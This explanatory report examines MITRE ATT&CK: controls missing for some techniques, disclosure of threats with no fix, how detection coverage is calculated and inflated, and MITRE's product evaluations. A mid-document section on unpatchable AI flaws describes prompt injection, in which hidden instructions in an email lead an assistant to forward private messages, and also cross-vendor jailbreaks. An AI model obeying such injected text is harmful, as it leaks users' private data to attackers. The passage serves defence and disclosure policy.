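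The paper illustrates this with two real groups, admin@338 and APT-C-36. Both run commands through scripting tools, and each combines this with techniques from two other tactics, making four in total. C is therefore 4 and h is 0.5, which gives a severity of about 3.76. Since both groups use the technique, its likelihood is 1 and its risk is also about 3.76. Only one group uses phishing, and it combines phishing with a single tactic, so its risk is 0.5.

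Four of the ten riskiest techniques in the full data were discovery techniques without a control. The formula may overstate their importance, since it gives a high score to anything attackers do often and in many kinds of attack, including actions that do no damage on their own, such as listing the files on a computer.

System Monitoring was linked to 120 techniques, the most of any control. To find a good starting set, Rahman and Williams grouped the 101 controls statistically by six of the metrics. One group of 20 controls was linked to 134 of the 135 techniques that had any control. These 20 controls were linked to at least one technique used by 98% of the attackers. On average, they were linked to 72% of an attacker's techniques. The other 81 controls together were linked to 111 techniques.

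The 72% figure is close to the maximum that the mapping allows, because most of the remaining techniques have no control. Adding the other 81 controls would hardly change it. Rahman and Williams conclude that technique coverage is the most important metric. The metrics tend to favour the same controls, but this agreement is less significant than it seems, since most of them count the same yes-or-no links in different ways.

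### What a missing control shows

Rahman and Williams write in their summary that the 53 techniques "cannot be mitigated by any existing controls". Their data show only that one mapping did not link these techniques to any controls. The Center's analysts started from ATT&CK's mitigations when they looked for controls, so they had no starting point for a technique without a mitigation. The 53 gaps therefore partly repeat the gaps in ATT&CK and are not independent evidence that defences don't exist.

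The preparatory techniques show that an entry can have its mitigation field filled in and still have no control. MITRE had created the Pre-compromise category before version 10, yet the mapping had a control for only one technique from these two tactics, Phishing for Information, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing useful details. MITRE doesn't list it under Pre-compromise, presumably because a company can defend against it, for example by training its staff.

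Rahman and Williams link a control to a technique if it helps to detect the technique, protect against it or recover from it, so a yes-or-no link in the mapping does not show that the control stops an attack. System Monitoring can come first under this rule even though monitoring may only reveal an attack, and somebody still has to respond.

Defenders can still respond to a technique that has no control. Rahman and Williams advise a company to shut down the relevant operations if it notices a suspicious program gathering information about a system. This defends against discovery, although the attacker will already have learned something by then.

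### Detection and recovery

Discovery is hard to prevent because attackers often do the same things as ordinary users. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Technicians use it to fix connections, but intruders also use it to learn about the network. A company could hardly ban the command, and an alert for every use would be excessive. The company can still record each use, which may help an analyst later if something else looks wrong.

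An intrusion usually takes many steps, so defenders don't have to prevent every one. If they can't stop an attacker from reading the network settings, they may still notice when the attacker uses them to reach another machine. For the same reason, MITRE's advice on Process Injection and Execution Guardrails is to try to block the attacker's tools earlier and look for malicious behaviour later. An entry with no known defence is less worrying if there are good defences against the steps before and after it.

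Recovery helps when both prevention and detection fail. If an attacker encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom, backups may allow the company to restore the files without paying. For techniques with no mitigation, Rahman and Williams recommend that organisations train their employees and concentrate more on detection and recovery.

Detection helps only if the defender has time to act on it, and recovery only if the damage is reversible. A hospital can restore deleted patient records from a backup, but the backup can't undo the disclosure of stolen ones. An empty mitigation field is therefore far more serious for a technique that causes immediate and permanent harm than for one that only prepares the next step of an attack. An AI risk database that includes both kinds of technique would need to record the difference, since the empty fields look the same.

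### Publishing a threat that has no fix

Maintainers who learn of a threat with no defence have to decide whether to publish it. One argument for publishing is that defenders can use a warning even without a fix. They can switch off an exposed feature, monitor it more closely or put off buying the product. Publication can also guide research. Rahman and Williams used their list of common attack techniques that had no controls to call for new controls against discovery techniques. They couldn't have made that list if MITRE had left techniques out until somebody found a defence.

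The main argument against publishing is that attackers can read the catalogue too. Strom and colleagues recommend ATT&CK to red teams as a "research roadmap" for developing actions that common defences may miss, and criminals could use it the same way. A list of techniques with no defence would be especially useful to them, because they would not have to test which ones work. Publication could also spread a technique from one skilled group to many less skilled ones.

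How much attackers gain from an entry with no known defence depends largely on what they already know. Rahman and Williams revealed little to attackers when they reported that System Information Discovery had no control, since 42% of the attackers in their data already used it. Most ATT&CK techniques come from reports of real attacks, so at least one attacker usually knows about them before MITRE does. That reasoning doesn't apply to a threat that a researcher has just discovered.

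Maintainers can also publish a threat without including instructions for carrying it out. Strom and colleagues note that analysts can often separate the techniques used in an incident from the sensitive information, even when the incident is confidential. A general description may be enough for a defender who needs to know what to look for, and it would help an attacker much less than a working exploit. Leaving out the instructions works less well when the hard part of an attack is thinking of it, because anyone who reads the description can then carry it out.

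### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have a standard compromise for flaws in particular products, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, which confirms it and prepares a patch. The vendor releases the patch at about the same time as the details become public, often with a CVE record, so defenders have a fix available when attackers learn about the flaw.

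The person who finds a flaw often sets a deadline, since the vendor might otherwise keep the flaw secret and never fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days. If there is no patch by then, the team can publish anyway, so coordinated disclosure sometimes makes a threat public when it has no fix. Supporters accept this because they expect deadlines to make vendors fix flaws faster overall.

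This procedure relies on vendors being able to produce patches, and they may fall behind even for ordinary software. If AI models find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, the backlog of unpatched flaws will grow.

The same models would also make secrecy less reliable. Keeping a flaw private for 90 days makes sense if attackers are unlikely to find it in that time. If researchers can use AI to find thousands of flaws, attackers with similar models can probably find some of the same ones. But publishing thousands of unfixed flaws at once would give attackers a large head start, and maintainers couldn't fix them any faster. It would probably be better to give maintainers more help with the repairs.

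### AI flaws that cannot be patched

Developers don't know how to completely remove some flaws in AI systems, so more help with repairs would not be enough. One such flaw is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as a web page or email. For example, an assistant that reads a customer's email might follow a hidden instruction to forward private messages to the attacker.

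Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. But a language model processes its instructions and the text it reads as one sequence. Developers can train it to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, but they can't remove the vulnerability by correcting a faulty line of code.

Training may make the attack less likely to succeed without making it impossible. Suppose a developer uses the 90 days to reduce an attack's success rate from one in three to one in fifty. An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer has made progress, but it isn't clear that anyone should mark the flaw as fixed.

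Other AI flaws affect several developers at once. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, may work on models from different companies. A private report to one company would then leave the others unprepared. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. These measures would help the right people learn about a flaw but wouldn't tell them how to remove it, and an unfixed flaw is harder to keep secret when more people know about it.

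Some developers release their models for anyone to download. If researchers find a flaw in one of these models, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the existing copies. Ordinary software has a similar problem when users don't install updates, but most of those users would be safer if they did, while someone who wants to misuse an AI model has good reason to keep the flawed version.

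When a flaw has no known defence, the finder and the developer need to agree on a condition for publishing the details other than the release of a patch. They could wait until the developer has limited the damage, for instance by requiring a person's approval before an AI assistant sends money. They could also announce the type of attack immediately but withhold the prompts that make it work. A database entry could then list the partial defences, with the attack's success rate against each and the model version tested. The maintainers would have to update these figures whenever attackers found a better prompt.

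## What detection coverage measures

When defenders can't prevent an attack technique, they try to detect it. Many of them sum up how well they do this with detection coverage, the percentage of listed techniques they can detect. A company that can detect 150 of 200 listed techniques has 75% coverage.

Security companies advertise their products' detection coverage, and consultants use it to audit their clients. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked. In a talk on the study, Virkud (2024) explains that a product with 90% coverage has at least one detection rule for 90% of ATT&CK's techniques. A detection rule searches records of activity on a company's computers, and the product raises an alert if the rule finds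 a match.

### What counts as detection

The definition doesn't specify what counts as detecting a technique. For example, an attacker who runs ipconfig.exe, which technicians also use to view network settings, is using a technique called System Network Configuration Discovery. In the design paper for ATT&CK, MITRE (2020) suggests that recording each use of the command may be enough "coverage" without any alert. But even a complete record of ipconfig.exe use may not cover the technique, because an attacker can get the same details from a PowerShell command, Get-NetIPConfiguration.

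Several companies could therefore claim to cover this technique and mean different things. One might only log each ipconfig.exe command, which helps analysts investigate an intrusion afterwards. Another might get an alert when the command runs in suspicious circumstances, such as just after someone opens an email attachment. A more thorough company might have alerts for the PowerShell command and every other procedure it knows about. Few will have hired testers to try all those procedures and confirm that the alerts arrive.

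MITRE calls coverage of every technique "unrealistic". Some behaviour is too ordinary to justify an alert. For example, a login with a stolen password looks, by itself, like any other login. Nobody can know every procedure for a technique in advance, because attackers keep changing them. MITRE lets each organisation decide what coverage means and how many rules a technique needs, but says that anyone who maps their defences to ATT&CK should be able to explain which procedures they cover. Some organisations also count preventive controls, as Rahman and Williams did in their metrics.

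### Ten techniques and nine scores

The definition of detection coverage matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that a company has a list of ten ATT&CK techniques and knows how many of 100 past intrusions at similar companies involved each one.

| Technique | Intrusions that involved it | Company records the data | Alert for at least one procedure | Alerts for all known procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
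| System Network Configuration Discovery | 80 | Yes | No | No |
| File and Directory Discovery | 70 | Yes | No | No |
| Valid Accounts | 70 | Yes | No | No |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OS Credential Dumping | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acquire Infrastructure | 30 | No | No | No |
| Scheduled Task/Job | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Process Injection | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
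| Inhibit System Recovery | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gather Victim Org Information | 10 | No | No | No |

The company has alerts for five of the ten techniques, so it could report 50% coverage. That figure would be 80% if the company counted recorded data as detection, and 20% if it required alerts for every known procedure.

The company could also give more weight to common techniques. The numbers in the second column add up to 400, and the five techniques with an alert account for 140 of that total, so coverage weighted by use is 35%. This is lower than 50% because the company has no alerts for the three most common techniques. Even 35% overstates coverage, since it counts every use of a scheduled task although the company's alert detects only some ways of creating one.

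Finally, the company could remove Acquire Infrastructure and Gather Victim Org Information from the list, because attackers rent servers and research their victims outside the company's network, where its security products can't detect this activity. The company would then have alerts for five of the remaining eight techniques.

| How the company counts | Data recorded | Alert for at least one procedure | Alerts for all known procedures |
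|---|---|---|---|
| All ten techniques, equally | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| All ten techniques, weighted by use | 90% | 35% | 10% |
| Eight techniques on its own network, equally | 100% | 62.5% | 25% |

The company's defences are the same in all nine cells, yet its coverage ranges from 10% to 100%. All the calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Recorded data matter most for reconstructing an intrusion, while interrupting one requires an alert.

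Weighting by use makes sense if the company wants to know how much of a typical attack it would notice, but it can mislead. Inhibit System Recovery, in which an attacker deletes or disables backups, is rare in this example, so it gets little weight, but it can do far more damage than listing files. The frequencies also come from intrusions that somebody discovered and investigated. Investigators will tend to undercount techniques that are hard to notice, so the weighting will make the company's failure to detect them seem less important.

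A company can reasonably leave out techniques that its product has no way of detecting, but if it removes every technique the product fails to detect, its coverage will always be 100%. It should decide which techniques to count before it looks at the results, and publish the ones it left out.

### When the catalogue changes

Even a company that uses all of ATT&CK has to choose what to count, because MITRE keeps reorganising the catalogue. When MITRE introduced sub-techniques in July 2020, the enterprise matrix went from 266 techniques to 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques.

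The reform could raise or lower a company's coverage without any change to its defences. MITRE merged two techniques, New Service and Modify Existing Service, into one sub-technique called Windows Service. A company that could detect only new services had covered one of the two techniques, but could now count the combined entry as covered. MITRE also dropped Commonly Used Port because it described most of the harmless traffic on a network. A company that had failed to detect that technique then had one fewer gap.

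Splitting has the opposite effect. In July 2020, Scheduled Task/Job had five sub-techniques for different scheduling tools on Windows, Linux and macOS. Suppose the company in the example has an alert for only one of them. If it replaces Scheduled Task/Job with the five sub-techniques, its list grows from 10 entries to 14. It still has alerts for five, so its coverage falls from 50% to 36%. If it counts only whole techniques, it can still report 50%.

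MITRE's split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 also affected scores calculated by tactic. A product with rules for at least one technique under every tactic used to score 14 out of 14. If all its Defense Evasion rules concern hiding, and none concerns disabling security tools, it now scores 14 out of 15. Scores within the old tactic are difficult to compare with new ones. For example, Virkud and colleagues found that all three commercial products they studied had rules for the same 20 of the 42 Defense Evasion techniques. To find out whether coverage had improved since then, an analyst would first have to sort the old techniques into the new tactics.

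The April release also increased the number of techniques from 216 to 222. A product that had covered exactly half of them would have fallen below 49% if its maker did nothing. The drop is arguably fair, because the product now leaves more known behaviour uncovered. But a customer who saw only the two percentages might think the product had got worse. Coverage figures therefore need a version number and a statement of whether they count techniques, sub-techniques or both. The maintainers of a young AI risk database should expect to reorganise it too, so any coverage figure based on it would need the same details.

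### Detection rules in real products

Virkud and colleagues examined how the makers of commercial products apply ATT&CK. They took the detection rules that three products were using in October 2022, along with Sigma, a public rule collection to which anyone can contribute. All four rule sets mainly cover activity on endpoints, meaning computers and servers. The rules have labels showing which ATT&CK techniques they are meant to detect. The researchers compared these labels with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK. They ignored sub-techniques because the makers did not usually label rules with them.

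| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

One Carbon Black rule detects the use of wevtutil.exe, a Windows tool for managing logs, to clear a log. The rule excludes two common legitimate uses. It is labeled Indicator Removal, a technique in which attackers destroy the traces they have left. This rule alone would make the technique count as covered, although attackers can destroy traces in many other ways. Carbon Black also has 142 rules for System Binary Proxy Execution, the technique that includes malicious help files, but together they add no more to the coverage figure than a single rule would.

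A rule can also count toward several techniques. About 15% of the commercial rules had more than one technique label. A Splunk rule that looks for certain Windows programs starting PowerShell has six labels, so it could add six techniques to the product's coverage. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024), which counts the rules for each technique in four public rule sets, warns that the counts overlap for this reason.

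Some rules are more useful than others. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines the chance that an alert means a real attack with the damage the attack could do. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the rules with high scores, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. Analysts are less likely to look at alerts with low scores, so about half of each product's coverage may be of little use to a busy team. The size of the drop depends on the filter, though. Carbon Black had no risk score, and keeping only its rules for severe attacks lowered its coverage less, from 55% to 46%.

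The three commercial products together had no rule for 53 techniques, or 28%. Rahman and Williams also found 53 techniques without a control, but the match is a coincidence. Their 53 included 19 discovery techniques, whereas the products' 53 included only six. An attacker who looks around a computer is often easier to detect than to stop.

To find out why the 53 techniques had no rules, three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions and detection advice for them. The most common reason, which applied to 21 techniques, was that the suggested detection method didn't work well, as MITRE itself said for 14 of them. Thirteen techniques involved systems other than endpoints, such as cloud servers, and eight took place on other organisations' websites or services. Some techniques had more than one reason. The researchers found no reason for two techniques, including Browser Information Discovery,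 which should be visible in ordinary logs.

These reasons suggest that a product with 55% coverage isn't necessarily worse than one with 79%. A vendor could raise its coverage by adding rules for techniques that are hard to distinguish from normal work, but its customers would get more false alarms. The vendors left large parts of ATT&CK uncovered even though they had a financial incentive to report a higher figure. Virkud and colleagues take this as evidence that much of ATT&CK is unsuitable for endpoint detection rules.

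### Different labels for the same attack

Virkud and colleagues then checked whether the products used the same labels for the same threats. They found 37 threats, such as malicious programs or criminal groups, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of them, the products had no technique label in common. Only one threat had exactly the same labels in each product. In total, 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%, matched.

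Some of this disagreement is harmless. A criminal group such as FIN7 does many things, and each product may have rules for a different part of its activity. The researchers also searched for threats by name, so they could have missed general rules that would catch the same threat without naming it.

Differences in labels are harder to explain when the rules look for almost the same thing. Elastic and Splunk have nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup.exe, a Windows tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels its rule Application Layer Protocol, a way for attackers to communicate with a computer they control, while Splunk uses Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, a way to steal data. Both labels are reasonable, but an analyst who sees Elastic's alert may conclude that the attacker wants to control the machine, while one who sees Splunk's may conclude that data are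 leaving it.

If these were a company's only rules for the two techniques, replacing Elastic with Splunk would remove its coverage of one technique and add coverage of the other, although the company could still detect much the same activity. Two companies can also cover the same technique but be able to detect different attacks. For these reasons, Virkud and colleagues consider ATT&CK useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of how well a product detects attacks.

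MITRE staff who discussed the findings agreed that evaluators should look at the details. One argued that different labels may not be a problem and could even be good. This is plausible for a skilled analyst, who can read the rule as well as its label, but it is little help to a buyer who has only the percentage.

### Coverage as a chance of protection

A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often chose products based on advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean they were "90% secure".

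At least one product encourages a similar reading, though for prevention instead of detection. ServiceNow sells software for managing IT and security work. Its *Technique mitigation coverage definitions* (2026) divides coverage of a technique into bands, from "Poor" for 1 to 20% to "Excellent" for 81 to 100%. ServiceNow tells customers in the "Good" band that their controls can prevent an attack in 41 to 60 percent of "the scenarios", and that the chances of an attack fall as coverage rises. The second claim can only be true of successful attacks, unless attackers know the customer's coverage and choose an easier victim.

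Measuring the share of attacks that controls stop requires testing them against a representative set of attacks. A percentage that comes from counting rules or controls doesn't measure this share, because one rule may stop nearly every attack of its type and another almost none.

Two companies can both report 50% detection coverage and have very different chances of detecting an intrusion. Suppose an attacker uses six techniques. If one company has an independent 50% chance of detecting each technique, its chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. If the attacker knows which techniques the other company can't detect and uses only those, that company's chance is zero. The difference comes from how attackers choose their techniques, which coverage doesn't measure.

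### Replaying a real group's attack

The best-known alternative to counting rules is to test products against a simulated attack, as MITRE has done since 2018 in its ATT&CK Evaluations. In each round, MITRE chooses one or more real attackers, recreates their typical attack in a test network where vendors have installed their products, and records what each product showed at each step. Vendors take part voluntarily and know in advance which attackers MITRE has chosen.

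*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the categories MITRE uses to classify detections. If an attacker dumps passwords from a computer's memory, a security product may show nothing. It may have telemetry, which is a record of the event that doesn't identify it as malicious, or it may raise a general alert that something malicious is happening. A better alert also gives the tactic, here stealing credentials, and the best alerts add the technique, here dumping them from memory.

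Shen and colleagues analysed about 16,400 results from the first four rounds. The number of participating vendors grew from 12 in the first round to 30 in 2022. For each product, they calculated two scores:

- Visibility is the number of steps the product recorded or flagged, divided by all the steps in the attack.
- Analytic coverage is the number of steps it flagged as malicious, divided by the number it recorded or flagged.

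Analytic coverage leaves out the steps a product missed, so a buyer needs the visibility score too. If a product sees ten steps out of 100 and flags all ten, its analytic coverage is 100% but its visibility is 10%.

The two scores also show why a technique is hard to detect. In the 2020 round, the average visibility of Email Collection was 95%, but products flagged it in only 38% of the cases they saw, presumably because ordinary users also read and save email. Access Token Manipulation, in which an attacker takes over another user's permissions, had a visibility of only 43%, but products flagged it in 81% of the cases they saw. Vendors therefore need to interpret their existing data better to detect more Email Collection, and mainly need to collect more data to detect more Access Token Manipulation.

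Products' average analytic coverage of techniques rose from about 70% in the 2020 round to 86% in the 2022 round. In 2022, half the products flagged at least 90% of the steps they saw. But MITRE used different attackers in each round and changed its categories, so some of the increase could have come from changes in the test rather than better products.

Measured coverage depends heavily on the attack chosen for the test. In the 2020 round, every product detected the steps in which the attacker used Archive Collected Data, a technique for compressing or encrypting stolen files. In 2022, only one product out of 30 did. The number fell because the attacker carried out the technique differently and left different traces, not because the products had become worse at detecting it. Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring coverage. A test result shows that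 a product detected particular procedures on a particular day, and it may be a poor guide to whether the product would detect other procedures for the same technique.

The step-by-step results also don't show whether a product connects the steps. In one of its 2022 blocking tests, MITRE ran only two steps, in which the attacker copied system information, and 12 of 22 products blocked them. In another test, 21 of 22 blocked a longer attack that began with a malicious Word document. An administrator might have a good reason to copy system information, but copying it is much more suspicious after someone has downloaded and run an unknown program.

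MITRE also didn't publish the number of false alarms for the first four rounds, so a product that raised an alert for everything could have achieved perfect coverage and been useless in practice.

### How vendors report 100%

MITRE publishes the results of the Evaluations without ranking the vendors, who can summarise the results as they like. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the 2020 attack. Shen and colleagues point out that MITRE divided these 20 steps into 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike saw 152 of these, which gave it 87% visibility, but raised alerts for only 64, or 37%. The claim of 100% could still be accurate if CrowdStrike counted a large step as detected whenever it saw any part of that step.

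The same thing happened in later rounds. According to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025), Palo Alto Networks was the only company to claim a "perfect score" in 2023. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%, but they counted some steps that their products recorded without raising an alert.

In 2024, MITRE made the test more realistic by adding harmless activity and recording how many alerts each product produced. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, the head of the programme said that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack, and that some vendors used special settings that turned noise into alerts. Customers would be unlikely to want these settings, because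 analysts would get too many false alarms.

SecurityWeek quotes an analyst who warns against trusting any vendor that claims 100%. Such a vendor has probably shown only the favourable results, used unrealistic settings or treated the test as a competition. But even a genuine perfect result can mean little for other attacks, as the results for Archive Collected Data show.

### The withdrawals of 2025

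Participation in the Evaluations fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The most prominent companies to withdraw in 2025 were Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft left first, writing on 13 June that it wanted to focus its resources on its internal security programme and on new products (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*). SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks announced their withdrawals on 12 September and gave similar reasons. Palo Alto Networks also advertised in its statement that it had detected 100% of the attack at the technique level in the previous two rounds.

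Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) includes other people's views on possible reasons. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part requires a lot of work. He said that MITRE tries to make each round harder and may have gone too far, and that it had let its regular meetings with vendors lapse. A product manager at another security company said the new measurement of alerts and the addition of cloud systems would require more preparation. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which took part that year, called the test "vendor theater" in which companies spend heavily on publicity instead of better security.

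These explanations are compatible. If a vendor has to spend months preparing for a test that is becoming harder, and customers expect a perfect result, it has more to lose than to gain by taking part. There is no good evidence that any of the three companies left because it expected to do badly, and two of them had done very well before.

The remaining 11 vendors had an average detection rate of almost 100%, according to Techzine. This was much higher than the 2024 average, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 2024 average included weaker products whose makers then left, the attacks were different, and MITRE had since changed the test to give more weight to reliable alerts with useful context.

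MITRE promised to bring back its meetings with vendors for the 2026 round. But in September, Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British company SE Labs. If large vendors spread across several tests, customers will find it harder to compare them. Competition between the programmes may improve the tests, although vendors could choose whichever one makes them look best.

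### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since proposed a finer unit than the technique, much as Shen and colleagues recommended. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) defines an implementation as a distinct way of carrying out a technique. It is more general than a procedure, which may depend on one attacker's choice of tool or settings. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows with PowerShell, with the schtasks.exe command or by changing the registry directly. If the Center knows of eight implementations and a company's rules detect two, its coverage is 2 out of 8, whereas the usual coloured matrix would show the technique in green, as covered.

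The Center also rates the quality of the signals that a rule uses. A robust signal is one that an attacker can't easily avoid, and a precise signal is one that seldom appears during normal work. The two qualities often conflict. A malicious program's file name may be very precise, but it isn't robust, because the attacker can rename the file. An attacker can hardly avoid starting a program, so that signal is robust, but it is imprecise because ordinary users start programs too.

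The Center built its list of implementations from ATT&CK's procedure examples and Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests. It used a language model to standardize the format of this material. It also wrote software that reads a company's rules and calculates their coverage, robustness and precision. MITRE's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applies the method to 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs and concludes that ATT&CK labels alone aren't enough to judge how deep or good the coverage is.

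A score of 2 out of 8 is much more informative than a green cell, because a defender can look up the other six implementations and write rules for them. But the Center calculates the score from the rules' text and the data they use, without running an attack. A rule could score well and still fail because somebody has misconfigured the computer that should supply the data. The eight are also only the known implementations, so if an attacker invents a ninth, the company will keep reporting 2 out of 8 until someone discovers the ninth.

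### Guidance for nearly every technique

ATT&CK now has much more advice on detection. Until October 2025, each technique had short notes on how to detect it. In version 18, MITRE replaced them with detection strategies and analytics. A strategy gives the general approach to recognising a technique, and its analytics describe what to look for on particular platforms, such as Windows or Linux.

Many detection strategies look for a chain of events rather than a single one. To detect a compromised software update, for instance, a defender looks for an installer writing a file, then the new program running for the first time, and then an unusual outgoing connection or a problem with the program's digital signature. Any of these events could be innocent on its own. This approach is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that products do better when they connect an attack's steps.

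| Version of ATT&CK | Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques | Detection strategies | Analytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, October 2025 | 691 | 691 | 1,739 |
| 19, April 2026 | 697 | 697 | 1,758 |
| 20, October 2026 | 706 | 703 | 1,770 |

The enterprise matrix had as many strategies as entries in the first two versions. In version 20, MITRE added a net nine entries and six strategies. If each strategy belongs to one entry, three entries have none, perhaps because they are new and the advice for them is unfinished.

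The number of strategies doesn't always equal the number of entries. The October 2026 matrix for industrial control systems has 106 strategies for 104 entries. The mobile matrix had 124 strategies for 124 entries in October 2025, but MITRE didn't announce "the beginnings of Detection Strategies in Mobile ATT&CK" until April 2026, so the earlier strategies were presumably little more than placeholders or converted notes.

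The number of analytics also depends on editorial decisions. Between April and October 2026, it rose from 96 to 302 in the matrix for industrial control systems, while the number of entries grew only from 97 to 104. In the October release, MITRE began linking detection strategies to particular platforms and types of equipment, so much of the increase probably came from splitting existing advice into more specific analytics.

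Near-complete guidance shows that MITRE has considered how to detect almost everything in the enterprise matrix, and it gives defenders somewhere to start, but it doesn't show that detection works. Virkud and colleagues had found 14 techniques without rules for which MITRE itself described the suggested detection as ineffective. If those techniques are still in the catalogue, nearly all of them must now have a strategy, but that doesn't make attackers any easier to distinguish from ordinary users. MITRE also has a strategy for System Network Configuration Discovery, where it had said that alerting on every use of ipconfig.exe would be excessive. Detection advice for every entry in an AI risk database would be equally weak evidence that anyone could notice those risks in practice.

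Reading all 703 strategies does not by itself give a company coverage under any definition. The company first has to collect the right data, which may be expensive or unavailable on older machines. Somebody then has to turn the advice into rules, adjust them until the false alarms are tolerable, and test them against real procedures. MITRE can write the guidance once for everyone, but each company has to do most of this work on its own network and repeat it when the network changes.

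## Threats that nobody has observed

MITRE writes detection guidance only for techniques in ATT&CK, and many people believe that it adds a technique only after attackers have used it. Trackr.Live, a reference site, states that theoretical attack patterns "do not enter the catalog". SCYTHE, which sells attack simulation software, infers that attackers must already be using two recent additions, Generate Content and Query Public AI Services, because MITRE has included them.

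The claim is close to the truth, since most techniques come from reports of real attacks, and MITRE describes the biggest change in version 20 as wider coverage of what attackers have recently done. Attackers may well be using both AI techniques. But MITRE's rules allow it to add a technique that nobody has seen an attacker use, so inclusion alone doesn't prove that attackers are using a technique.

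### Four categories of evidence

In the 2020 edition of ATT&CK's design paper, MITRE sorts the evidence for a technique into four categories.

| Category | Evidence that attackers use the technique | What MITRE considers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources describe its use | Whether the sources are reliable |
| Reported, non-public | Private sources describe its use | Whether public sources show that the technique exists |
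| Underreported | Attackers probably use it, but reports are missing or the evidence is circumstantial | Whether the source is credible |
| Unreported | No public or private source describes its use | How useful the technique is and how likely attackers are to use it |

The name "unreported" is a little misleading, since there may have been no attacks to report. The category can include a new method that a red team has published but nobody has seen in a real attack. MITRE then has no evidence of use to assess, so it has to make a forecast.

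MITRE gives two reasons for looking beyond reports of advanced attackers. First, attackers have adopted methods from published research before, so a red team's paper can be an early warning. Second, there are fewer reports of advanced attackers targeting Linux and Mac computers than Windows ones. If MITRE had accepted only those reports, the catalogue would have listed few techniques for Linux and Mac, and readers might have concluded that those systems were safer. For these systems, MITRE can use reports of ordinary attacks instead, provided the technique fits the way advanced attackers usually behave.

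These exceptions go back to at least the 2018 edition, in which Strom and colleagues described offensive research as a source of techniques, alongside public reports of incidents.

MITRE can add a technique to its catalogue without evidence that anyone has used it, but it requires a reference for each link between a technique and a named group. It also tells analysts not to fill gaps in a report with assumptions. For example, if a report mentions only that a group communicated by web traffic, analysts should not assume the group used port 80, the numbered channel that web traffic usually uses, because attackers sometimes choose another port.

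ATT&CK's entries don't show which of the four categories a technique falls into. The best clue is the list of procedure examples, which cite real cases. But a technique with no examples isn't necessarily theoretical, because when a report doesn't attribute an attack to a named group, MITRE typically cites the report in the technique's description instead. A reader may have to follow the references to find out whether anyone has used a technique.

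### Why SQL injection has no entry of its own

Evidence that attackers have used a technique is not enough on its own for it to get its own entry in ATT&CK. MITRE gives the example of SQL injection, which ATT&CK treats as a detail of the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application.

The maintainers first consider what the attacker gains. SQL injection can let an attacker change data, run further malicious code or get into a network, so it could serve several tactics. The maintainers then look at how attackers have used it. Attackers are known to use SQL injection to break into web servers. They could also use it to move between machines inside a network, but reports of this are scarce.

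Next, the maintainers compare the variants and find that none needs its own entry, because defenders can look for all of them in much the same logs and prevent most of them with the same secure programming. MITRE recommends adding the details to the existing technique for attacks on exposed web servers and databases. That covers the use that has good evidence and leaves out movement inside a network.

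MITRE reaches the opposite conclusion about Process Injection and lists it as its own technique, because many groups use it, it differs from related ways of running code, and its variations are distinct enough to become sub-techniques.

The matrix has no cell for SQL injection, a common attack, but could have one for a published method that no attacker has used. It is therefore not a reliable guide to which attacks are used in practice, and an attack missing from it may still be a threat.

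### Should a catalogue wait for attacks?

MITRE argues mainly that relying on incidents keeps out techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or not useful enough. Defenders have limited time. A team that writes and tests two detection rules a week would need almost seven years to write one for each of ATT&CK's 706 techniques and sub-techniques. If half the entries were speculative and the team couldn't tell which, it would spend more than three of those years on attacks that might never happen.

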